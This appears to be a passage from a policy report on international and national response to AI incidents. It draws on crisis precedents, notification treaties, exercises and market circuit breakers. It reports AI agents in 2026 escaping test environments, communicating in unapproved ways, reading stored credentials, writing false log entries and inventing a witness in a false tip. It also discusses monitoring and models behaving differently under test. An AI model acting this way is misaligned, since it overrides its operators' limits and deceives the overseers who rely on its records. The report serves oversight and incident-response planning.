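The most detailed study of how a crisis might change coordination between countries is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China has made binding agreements on AI close to impossible, and that a crisis could briefly make them possible. It compares three earlier crises, using published research and interviews with experts.

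During the 2007–08 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries could act quickly because they already had staff, powers and contacts abroad, and understood how one bank's failure spreads to others. The major economies were all in trouble at once, which gave them reason to cooperate. Governments then strengthened existing bodies, for example by turning the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, even though the crisis hurt them too.

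WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. The number of infections doubled about every 80 minutes on average if it started from one machine, or about every 130 minutes if it started from 100. Private firms and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre exchanged information informally. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. By the first evening, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name. The attack cost the National Health Service £92 million.

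The study cites COVID-19 as its example of failure. The World Health Organization (WHO) had no enforcement powers, governments blamed each other, and each country largely chose its own measures. Experts' advice became a political issue, and the origin of the virus was in dispute.

From these cases Chatham House draws four factors that influence whether a crisis leads to effective governance:

- Framing. Governments cooperate more readily if they see the event as a shared danger instead of one country's mistake.
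- Legitimate authority. Somebody must be able to decide quickly, and others must accept that person's right to do so.
- Existing channels. Officials can use a law, forum or procedure in a crisis much faster than they can invent one.
- Aligned incentives. Reforms last only if the main players still benefit from them once the emergency is over.

The four factors are plausible, but three cases that differ in almost every respect can't show how much each one matters. The study is also mainly about the rules that governments make after a crisis, and a quick response doesn't always lead to such rules. WannaCry ended within a day but led to little international governance. The person who ended it had no official authority, which suggests that an incident can sometimes end quickly without most of the four factors. In the first hours of an AI incident, existing channels and authority probably matter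 most. Incentives matter more afterwards, although they also affect whether a company or government sends the first warning.

### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House proposes that governments write "off-the-shelf" agreements now and adopt them when a crisis creates the political will. Negotiators would settle the scope, main duties and wording in advance, and divide the text into modules that governments could choose from to fit the event. Crossing an agreed red line would trigger particular procedures, such as reporting a threat when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. Chatham House cites as a precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft was ready years before other governments would accept it.

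A treaty drafted in advance could save months of negotiation, but it probably would not help on the first day of an incident. Governments would still have to sign it, and many would need their parliaments to ratify it. The Kigali Amendment, adopted in 2016, did not enter into force until 2019. The parts needed within hours, such as contact points and permission to share logs, would have to be in force already. Governments could sign those parts now and keep the more contentious ones, such as limits on developing models, as drafts.

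The study also suggests that the network of AI institutes host teams of technical experts from allied countries, who would help diagnose and contain an incident. This is one of its more practical proposals, because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. But the network would need a new mandate, and its members would have to decide beforehand who pays, who may see a company's logs and whether a visiting team can give instructions. A team of allies would also do little good if the agents were running in China.

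### Nuclear accidents and epidemics

Two existing treaties require governments to warn other countries. The first, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident almost three days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later.

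The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state concerned must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply further information. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all hours. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to.

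Serious nuclear accidents are rare, so governments have rarely had to follow the rule. Japan informed the IAEA about the Fukushima plant on the day of the 2011 tsunami, but the agency's head flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for better information. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country has accepted responsibility. The levels were harmless, so a government could also have argued that the convention did not apply.

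The International Health Regulations cover many more events and set deadlines. Member states of the WHO revised them in 2005, after China had been slow to disclose the SARS epidemic. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 hours after that assessment to notify the WHO. It has to notify if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
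2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

The WHO can also act on information from other sources and ask the government to confirm it. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. At the end of 2019, the WHO's office in China found a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It asked the authorities for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January, so China missed the deadline by about a day. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

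Governments that promptly report an incident may face restrictions from other countries. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the next day, and dozens of countries soon imposed travel restrictions too. A government that reports an escaped AI agent could similarly see other countries block its companies' models, so a treaty on AI incidents would need to limit such reactions. The International Health Regulations already require governments not to restrict travel more than necessary, but many governments ignored this rule after South Africa's report.

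### Where the comparison with AI fails

Both treaties put the duty to notify on governments, which usually hear about a reactor accident or an outbreak from plants, hospitals and laboratories that they supervise. An AI developer may know about an incident that the government has not heard of. Suppose a treaty copied the health deadlines, and a Californian developer took the full 15 days that state law allows to report a critical incident. With 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification, the warning could reach other countries on day 18. It could take longer if California did not forward the report to the federal government. An international deadline would therefore do little to speed up warnings until developers had to report quickly to their own governments.

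Other countries also find it harder to check on an AI incident than on a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak. Radiation sets off instruments abroad, and physicists can use wind patterns to estimate where it came from. An outbreak shows up when sick travellers arrive in foreign hospitals. Tracing an AI agent's traffic may lead only to another victim, as it could have in July. Distance doesn't protect countries either, so the developer's government can't map those at risk as it could for a radioactive cloud.

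Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle for AI incidents than for nuclear accidents. A report on an AI incident may reveal what a country's best models can do and which flaws they exploit, both of which matter to its armed forces. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents does not require countries to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and governments would probably insist on a similar exception for military AI. An AI treaty would then exclude some of the incidents that a rival would most want explained.

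The health regulations' four questions might transfer quite well to AI incidents, though, with "safety" in place of "public health". In the Hugging Face intrusion, the damage was arguably not serious, but the event was unusual, and agents with internet access could clearly have reached other countries. With yes answers to two of the questions, the United States would have had to report an incident that California's threshold did not cover. The questions need some judgement, but officials can answer them before anyone has counted the damage.

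### The UN or a few capable states

People who want a UN-based mechanism point out that an AI incident can harm any country, while only a few countries have frontier developers. A group limited to those few might warn its own members first, or write rules that suit them, as rich countries did after 2008. A UN body could also pass messages between governments that refuse to speak to each other.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, and a scientific panel of 40 members presented a report there. But the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027, and the panel's chairs declined to make policy recommendations, according to Tanner and colleagues. Neither body has a role in handling incidents. China is also building a rival organisation, which 29 countries have agreed to establish.

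Supporters of smaller arrangements prioritize speed and expertise. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, accepts the need for a global conversation but argues that the United States and China must lay its foundation. Elmgren and Koh prefer two-party arrangements because each additional party brings its own political agenda and makes coordination harder. Chatham House takes a middle position. It considers multilateral forums too slow for an emergency but thinks they can supply the common language that faster channels need. It suggests that the UN's technology office could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents.

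Smaller arrangements are more practical, at least for the first call. Connecting all 193 UN members directly to each other would take 18,528 lines. But most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, and connecting every country to just those two governments would take 383 lines, including the one between Washington and Beijing. Governments could meet most of this need with a published list of phone numbers that somebody answers at night. They already have such a list for cyber incidents, a UN directory that opened in 2024 and has more than 100 participating states. They could add an AI specialist to each entry without waiting for a treaty.

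The case for the UN is stronger when many countries need a warning. An American official trying to stop an agent will not have time to call 190 governments, and may forget the ones without a US alliance or a large embassy. The nuclear convention lets a state warn the countries at risk directly or have the IAEA pass on the message. An AI agreement could require the developer's government both to call the countries where it knows the agent is active and to send a short technical notice to an international office, which would forward it to everyone else. That office would need staff on duty and permission to forward a notice before every government had approved the wording, but it would not need to investigate anything.

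## Plans, exercises and standing teams

An office that forwards warnings at night needs someone on duty who knows what they can do without a minister's approval. A government can settle most of this before an incident. The usual preparations are a written plan with a named lead, severity levels, contacts who answer at any hour, specialists on call, secure channels to developers, and exercises. These cost little compared with a serious incident, and experts often recommend them, but the evidence that they save time is weaker than those recommendations suggest.

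### Plans and severity levels

A written plan mainly shortens the decision stage, because officials who already know who leads don't have to spend the first day working it out. It can also speed up assessment by listing the specialists a duty officer should call. A few officials can write one in a few months. The political difficulty is greater, since naming one agency as the lead means telling the others that they are not, and drafters may be tempted to write that everybody will "coordinate". The plan should give a duty officer one name, one telephone number and a list of measures that the named person can order alone.

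Severity levels help with assessment and decision by settling in advance how serious an event must be before senior officials get involved. The United States already has such a scale for cyber incidents. In CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, the top level, "Emergency (Black)", is for imminent threats to wide-scale critical services, the stability of the national government or American lives. A federal agency that reports an incident does not have to identify the attacker or estimate the potential impact, because CISA's staff assess both. The same division of work would suit AI incidents, because a hospital, for example, can describe what happened to its machines but can rarely tell whose AI agent did it.

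CISA's score also takes account of potential impact, so a fast-growing incident can rank high before it has done much damage.

A rating scale is easy to write, but officials need practice to apply it consistently. For example, an official using the Institute for Security and Technology's scale could have defended rating the July intrusion at either level 1 or level 4. Officials could reduce such disagreements by rating the 2026 incidents together now and keeping the results as worked examples.

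### Contacts, specialists and secure channels

A contact who answers around the clock reduces the time it takes to notify an agency. If an agency reads incoming reports only from 9am to 5pm, Monday to Friday, a report that arrives at a random moment waits about 15 hours on average, and one that arrives just after 5pm on a Friday waits 64 hours. Harm that doubles every 12 hours grows about 40-fold in that time.

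Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works perhaps 35 of them after leave and training. If each person costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the post costs $1 million a year, a tenth of CAISI's budget. An on-call roster is far cheaper, because the official on call each week receives only a small allowance, though they might need half an hour to start work. The roster seems better value for a small institute that may get few urgent calls. CISA already has staff on duty at all hours, who could take the first call and alert the AI specialist.

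Teams of specialists can assess an incident faster, but a government can hardly pay dozens of AI experts to wait for an emergency. The US Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which dates from the 1970s, draws most of its members from the national laboratories, where they work ordinary jobs between call-outs. An AI team could work the same way, with members from CAISI, universities and security firms. Some of the best candidates would be employees of AI developers, so the government would need rules to keep them away from incidents involving their employer or its competitors.

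The EU pays for something similar in cybersecurity. Its Cybersecurity Reserve has €36 million over three years to keep private security firms ready to help after a major attack, and governments can put any unused hours towards testing and preparation. For an AI incident, the firms would also need people who can interpret an agent's logs and, like the METR and Redwood team, a lot of computing power. Governments should arrange that computing power in advance.

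Secure channels to developers save time during notification and again during assessment, when officials need logs. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes a continuous exchange of safety knowledge between companies, researchers and governments from a formal incident report to a designated authority. There is a good case for having the same people handle both, because officials and engineers who exchange technical notes every month will know each other's phone numbers and find it easier to tell whether a report is genuine.

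The channel should not depend on the developer's ordinary network. The July agents read stored credentials inside OpenAI, so agents in a worse incident might be able to read the company's email to the government. A separate phone and an agreed way to confirm the caller's identity would cost little.

### The American guidance of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on 16 October 2026, after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments that summer. It is the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for such environments, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The table lists the ten voluntary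 practices in groups, with the part of a government's response time that each group could shorten.

| Stage | Practices | Delay it could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Mostly action |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Check and secure the monitors | Detection |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Assessment and action |
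| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | None, but it may prevent a repeat |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Notification |

The containment practices are to give agents only the access their task requires, restrict their contact with each other and the internet, and build ways to cut them off quickly.

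The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that it was not instructed to take and that go against its operator's limits. Those limits can be explicit or implicit. In the case of the false murder tip in Philadelphia, Anthropic had not told its model to avoid using forms, but any operator would expect a model not to invent a witness.

The definition also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the developer. In a press release four days later, NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer that relied on the press release might decide that an escape within its own network did not count.

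Companies should run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Including reporting is sensible, because if OpenAI's staff had needed to contact a foreign health agency during a drill, they might have discovered that their only address for it was a public inbox. The practice on drills is a single sentence without a required frequency or standard, so a company could follow it with one easy drill a year.

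Hoefer explains that the agencies want companies to preserve records, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and then write an after-action report. The agencies also ask for tamper-resistant logs. These would prevent later changes to a record, but not entries that were false from the start, like some of those in the July transcripts. To prevent such entries, a company would need to record the commands somewhere the agents could not influence.

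Under the practice on notifying government, OpenAI could have reported its 5 July security incident while the hacking tests were paused. But the practices are voluntary, so a company that waits a month to report an incident breaks no rule.

The agencies also recommend "shut down policies" that set out when a model or test should go offline, and want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart work. Executive involvement makes more sense for restarting than for pausing. If a night-shift engineer has to find an executive before stopping a test, the agents will have more time to do damage, while a mistaken pause usually wastes some computing time. A company could let the engineer stop a test alone and require an executive to approve the restart after a briefing on earlier warnings, which OpenAI's leaders did not have in July.

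The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and scores for incident severity, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, one developer's "level 3" may not mean the same as another's, and officials will have to reassess each report.

### Help for victims

The guidance is of limited use to the organisation an agent breaks into. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that it leaves victims "dangerously exposed". This is somewhat harsh, since one practice covers coordinating with affected parties and another is for companies to create channels for outsiders to report incidents. The maintainer who rejected malicious code from agents at Britain's AI Security Institute could have used such a channel if there had been a way to tell whose agents they were.

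But both practices depend on the developer. A hospital that finds an unknown agent in its network on a Saturday needs to know what to disconnect, what to record and whom to call, and guidance for AI laboratories doesn't cover this. In early December, more than four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, CISA issued defensive guidance for government agencies and critical infrastructure facing AI-driven attacks. The guidance calls for faster containment (Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

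CISA had started preparing earlier, in June 2024, when it held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security. In a four-hour session, more than 50 specialists from government and industry talked through a cyber incident involving an AI system. After a second exercise, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, which explains what information companies can voluntarily share about an AI-related cyber incident and how CISA will use it. The playbook would have been better suited to the Hugging Face intrusion than to the visa forms.

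In May 2026, two months before that intrusion, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. They discussed attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, as well as current practices, gaps in preparation and who should do what. NIST announced the resulting report, IR 8621, on 2 November (NIST, *Workshop on AI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST lists further work on monitoring and evidence, on sharing information, and on an update to its general guidelines for cyber incidents. It also still wants to clarify how responsibilities divide between a model's developers, the companies that deploy it and its users.

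That last item could delay the response to an incident. If an agent built on one company's model misbehaves while working for a second company on a cloud run by a third, each might reasonably expect another to act first. The companies need to decide in their contracts who acts first, or have a regulator decide for them.

### China's national plan and a proposal for Australia

China's national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents since February 2025. The country's emergency system divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. It sorts emergencies into four levels, usually translated as ordinary, relatively major, major and extraordinarily major. Generally, county officials direct the response to ordinary events and provincial officials direct it for the top two levels, with help from the national government if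 necessary.

In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a response guide for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide, which is recommended but not legally binding, also uses four levels and four phases. China's binding rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report the more serious incidents within an hour and most other network operators to report them within four hours. These deadlines are much shorter than the 15 days in California's AI law, but the rules wouldn't necessarily cover an agent that misbehaved without hacking anything.

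A general system gives officials regular practice. A provincial duty officer who has handled floods and factory fires already knows how to raise the level of an event and call for help. But no province is obviously responsible for an AI agent. Its developer may be in Hangzhou, its servers in Guizhou and its victims in many places, so local officials could each see a small part of the event and rate it as ordinary.

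Officials may also hesitate to send bad news upward. After the SARS epidemic, China built an online system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to national authorities. In the first weeks of COVID-19, hospitals in Wuhan did not use it as intended.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* compares China's system with frontier developers' own safety policies. These policies typically say which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. The paper finds that they match the first two phases, prevention and monitoring, and recommends that Chinese regulators require developers to have such policies and to evaluate for catastrophic risks. This would probably help companies notice a danger earlier, but officials would still need their own plans for the other two phases, response and recovery.

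Another proposal is for Australia to adopt an AI crisis plan. The country's crisis management framework already names a lead minister and a coordinating agency for the main kinds of hazard, so an AI plan could add to it rather than create a new system. In the Medicare case, the prime minister's office could have heard about a week sooner if staff had been required to pass any report of an AI agent's intrusion to a named official the same day, though this rule would not have made OpenAI send its email any earlier.

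China's plan gives officials grounds to act on an AI incident but doesn't describe what an escaped agent looks like, and Australian officials also had trouble recognising one. Both countries would benefit from giving duty officers a specialist to call and a short list of signs that an event involves AI.

### What earlier proposals achieved

Wasil and colleagues (2024) examined three possible emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing the weights of a powerful model, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They drew on fields such as counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing what will happen or when. They wanted the US government to monitor AI progress more closely and plan responses to plausible threats and worst cases.

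A year later, Somani and colleagues at RAND focused on loss of control. They found that detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators. A model might also behave differently in a test than in use, and nobody can reliably monitor a model that anyone can download and modify. They recommended measures for detecting a loss of control, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it.

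Governments and companies have since done part of what the two papers proposed, but others were calling for similar measures, and the papers may have had little influence. The table's entries on reporting laws are based on Fischer and Presta.

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal response plans for worst cases | No federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold |
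| A shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it | US agencies have defined a control incident but not a common severity scale |
| Mandatory reporting | Law in California and the EU, and in New York and Illinois from 2027; no clear federal duty |
| Escalation procedures and regular exercises at developers | Voluntary US practices since October |
| Protection for whistleblowers at developers | California's SB 53 protects some employees |
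| Fast and flexible containment | A voluntary US practice; OpenAI's full shutdown took ten days in July |

Progress has mostly been in what companies should do and report. The U.S. government has done less to prepare its own response. A developer reporting an incident can follow guidance on what evidence to keep, but the official who takes the report has no published plan for what to do next.

### Whether exercises save time

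*Train as you fight* (2026), a CyberScoop commentary, argues that checklists and plans are not enough, and that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to expose their blind spots. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues that a completed assessment cannot show whether defences and response procedures will work together, and recommends shared criteria for exercises. Both are opinion pieces by people who work in the field. Measurements of how much time exercises save are harder to find, and most are weak.

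IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2023* covered 553 organisations that had suffered a breach. Those with a response team and a tested plan took 252 days on average to find and contain it, about 18% less than the 306 days taken by those with neither. But organisations that test their plans probably also have larger budgets and better monitoring, and the survey can't separate these effects. IBM also sells incident-response services, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. And a saving of weeks in a process that lasts most of a year is weak evidence about whether a government could save hours.

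Some of the clearest measurements come from hospitals. Siassakos and colleagues (2009) studied a Bristol maternity unit that introduced annual team training for emergencies such as a prolapsed umbilical cord, which can cut off a baby's oxygen. The median time from diagnosing a prolapse to delivery fell from 25 minutes to 14.5. The study compared one hospital before and after the training, so other improvements may have contributed. Maternity teams also train for a known emergency with a known treatment, whereas officials in an AI incident may not know what has gone wrong or how to fix it. The result supports rehearsing routine steps, such as reaching a developer's duty engineer or convening the right officials, more than rehearsing difficult judgements.

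For larger emergencies, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the research and found that exercises improve participants' knowledge and confidence and reveal gaps in plans. It found much less evidence about how the same people or organisations performed in a real emergency. Participants' confidence is a poor substitute for that evidence, because an easy exercise can also make people confident.

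An exercise can also reveal a fault that nobody then fixes. In May 2016 the emergency services in Greater Manchester rehearsed a terrorist attack. The police duty officer was overloaded and did not properly inform the other services, which delayed them. A year later a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. In one of the main failures of the response, the duty officer was again overloaded and did not tell the fire and ambulance services about a crucial decision. Fire crews reached the scene more than two hours after the explosion.

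Exercises are therefore worth running mainly because they can find faults, provided somebody has the job and the budget to fix them. They are at least cheap. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. CISA's four-hour exercise in 2024 took more than 200 hours of participants' time, or about $20,000 at $100 an hour, plus the work of preparing it. Such an exercise could be worth the money even if it only revealed that an emergency phone number was out of date.

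Governments could also improve the evidence at almost no cost. The organisers of an exercise could record how long participants take to reach the developer, agree who leads and order a first measure. They could repeat the exercise six months later with a different scenario, and compare teams that had trained in between with teams that had not. This would be better evidence than asking participants whether they found the day useful, though it would not prove that a trained team would be faster in a real incident.

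### Plans for the wrong event

Many people doubt that officials can plan for AI incidents, because the next one will differ from the last. Before June 2026, few planners would have written a scenario in which an agent researching medical spending breaks into a statistics portal. The official inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19 concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", because its plans were mainly for influenza. A detailed plan can do harm if officials keep following it when it no longer fits the facts.

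Existing cyber plans may not suit AI incidents. According to Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week* (2026), many organisations have tested their cyber plans but few have updated them for AI incidents. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Incident Response* (2026) argues that traditional playbooks fail for autonomous AI. Under an ordinary cyber plan, responders find the intruder and revoke the stolen password. Those steps are little help when a company's own agent uses access the company gave it to do something nobody asked for.

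Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that ordinary response frameworks do not deal adequately with systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe. Responders who can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than necessary. A hospital might turn off all its AI tools, including some that doctors rely on, because one misbehaved. The institute therefore proposes assessing beforehand how well people can observe and contain an AI system, so that responders can shut down one part and leave the rest running.

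How often a plan has to fit depends on what it saves and what it wastes. Suppose it saves 24 hours if it fits the event but costs six hours if it misleads people. With harm that accrues at a steady rate, the plan is worth having if the chance that it fits, p, satisfies

p × 24 > (1 − p) × 6

which means any chance above 20%. If harm doubles every 12 hours, the chance has to be higher, about 36%. Saving 24 hours then cuts the harm by three quarters, while losing six hours increases it by 41%.

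Plans are more likely to be useful if they separate the steps that apply to nearly every incident from those that apply to only one kind. A duty officer will need the developer's telephone number, a way to preserve logs and authority to spend money whether an AI agent has broken into a bank's systems or fabricated a witness. Instructions for isolating a particular kind of data centre belong in an annex that officials can skip when it isn't relevant. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did not know whether they were facing China, terrorists or rogue AI agents, but they still agreed on several useful measures.

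The specific scenario in an exercise sometimes closely resembles the emergency that follows. In December 2019, South Korean health officials held a tabletop exercise about a family who came home from China with an unidentified pneumonia. The country confirmed its first COVID-19 case a month later. Officials credited the exercise with helping them develop tests quickly, though they had also reformed their laws and laboratories after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. They were lucky with the scenario, but much of the work, such as identifying an unknown virus and tracing patients' contacts, would have been useful for many other diseases.

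Exercises can also prepare people for surprises if the organisers include some. Halfway through a session on a hacked hospital, they could reveal that the agent belongs to a friendly government's laboratory, that the first report was wrong, or that the named lead is on a plane. Participants would then learn which parts of their plan still worked.

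## Measures agreed in advance: triggers and automatic halts

Even a well-rehearsed official has to decide during the emergency, with few facts and under pressure from everyone who stands to lose from a shutdown. A trigger lets officials make that decision beforehand, in calmer conditions. It is a condition fixed in advance that, once met, sets off a measure without a new decision. Its designers have to settle the condition, the measure, who carries it out, and how it ends.

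OpenAI could have set a trigger for its hacking tests in June 2026. For example, the engineer on call would stop a test if agents communicated in an unapproved way, and an executive would decide when to restart it. This rule would have stopped the test on 27 June. It would probably also have stopped some harmless tests, and whether such a rule is worth having depends largely on how many.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

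Stock exchanges have used triggers since 1988, and their experience shows how triggers work and how they fail. On 6 May 2010, at 2:32pm New York time, a mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for 9% of trading volume, whatever the price. Within 13 minutes, according to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, outstanding offers to buy the contract had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

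At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to recover. But some individual shares kept falling, and traders completed more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices had returned to near their earlier levels.

The crash and recovery on May 6, 2010 took 36 minutes. Regulators published preliminary findings 12 days later, according to the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator. The full findings took almost five months, until the end of September, and the recommendations followed in February 2011 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). The five-second pause could start without an explanation of the crash, because the software only had to detect that the next trades would push the price outside a set range. Buyers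 might have returned without the pause, but it caused very little disruption.

American exchanges also had market-wide "circuit breakers", which halt all trading after a steep fall, but these did not trigger that afternoon. The exchanges had introduced them after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. In 2010 the first halt required a 10% fall, and the Dow fell about 9%. The rules also barred a first-level halt after 2:30pm, so a 10% fall that late in the day would not have stopped trading either.

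The exchanges had chosen 10% because an earlier trigger was too sensitive. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and industry advisers, describes the changes. In 1988 the first halt required a fall of 250 points, which was then 12%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, but in October 1997 a fall of that size, only 4.5%, halted trading. A second halt closed the market for the day at about 7%. The exchanges then switched to percentage triggers.

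AI triggers can become outdated similarly. A threshold based on a model's score on a particular test or the computing power used to train it may describe a rare and dangerous system one year and an ordinary product two years later. A review date in the rule would require someone to check whether the threshold is still appropriate.

### The halts of March 2020

Under the rules that followed the 2010 crash, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to COVID-19. On 16 March, the index had fallen 7% one second after the market opened.

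More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly each time. But the Chicago futures exchange did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff halted trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call, which took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. Those staff were already on the call and expecting a halt, so an AI trigger that depends on someone reading an email would be much slower.

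The exchanges and their data systems test the mechanism four times a year. While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a full-day halt, and later aligned them. Developers could test their shutdown procedures in the same way. If it had rehearsed, OpenAI might have learned before July 2026 that it lacked a complete list of related models.

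The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm, though its members came from the exchanges that run the mechanism and from large trading firms. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares stock prices and trades around the halts. It finds that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after reopening, but that trading volume also increased and more investors bought the stocks that had fallen furthest. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the trigger and thinks the market would probably have coped without the halts.

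A trigger can also change people's behaviour before it is reached. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt, so they sell sooner, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. The paper also finds that volatility in actual S&P 500 futures trading rises as the market approaches the trigger. The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, but its evidence was mainly that prices in March 2020 did not settle at those levels.

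China had a worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% move and a full-day halt after a 7% move. The market hit both triggers on the first day of trading. It hit them again on the fourth day and closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the scheme, saying that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect" (Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016)). Analysts blamed triggers that were too low and too close together. Researchers disagree about whether the magnet effect occurred in those four days.

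AI incidents don't involve a crowd of sellers, but a developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold might still rush to release it before the test. The Chinese case suggests leaving a wide gap between a mild first measure and a severe second one, so that the first doesn't start a rush to act before the second takes effect.

### A weekend in March 2023

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, a power agreed in advance still needed a human decision. On 9 March 2023 the bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and officials feared that uninsured customers of other banks would withdraw their money too.

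The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which can leave large depositors with losses. A 1991 law contains an exception for risks to the whole financial system. Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023) explains that the Treasury Secretary must consult the president and have written recommendations from two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The authorities all agreed within the weekend, and on Sunday 12 March, Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that depositors would have access to all their money on Monday morning and that banks, rather than taxpayers, would pay for any losses.

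Three days is quick for a decision involving the president and three institutions. Nobody had to draft a law or argue about who was entitled to decide. An AI law could similarly name the officials who must agree to an emergency measure and the findings they must make.

The quick response did not save Silicon Valley Bank, which had already failed, or Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed that same Sunday. Four days later, 11 banks deposited $30 billion in a third bank, First Republic, to support it (FDIC (2023)), but it failed on 1 May. The government had been slower before the crisis. The Federal Reserve (2023) found in its own review that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank was and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did identify.

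The same 1991 law contains a trigger that requires regulators to impose set restrictions as a bank's capital falls below set levels. The trigger had no effect on Silicon Valley Bank, which counted as "well capitalised" until it failed. The bank had lost billions on bonds as interest rates rose, but the capital measure left out most losses on bonds it had not sold. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that supervisors also assess forward-looking risks.

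### Safety policies as triggers

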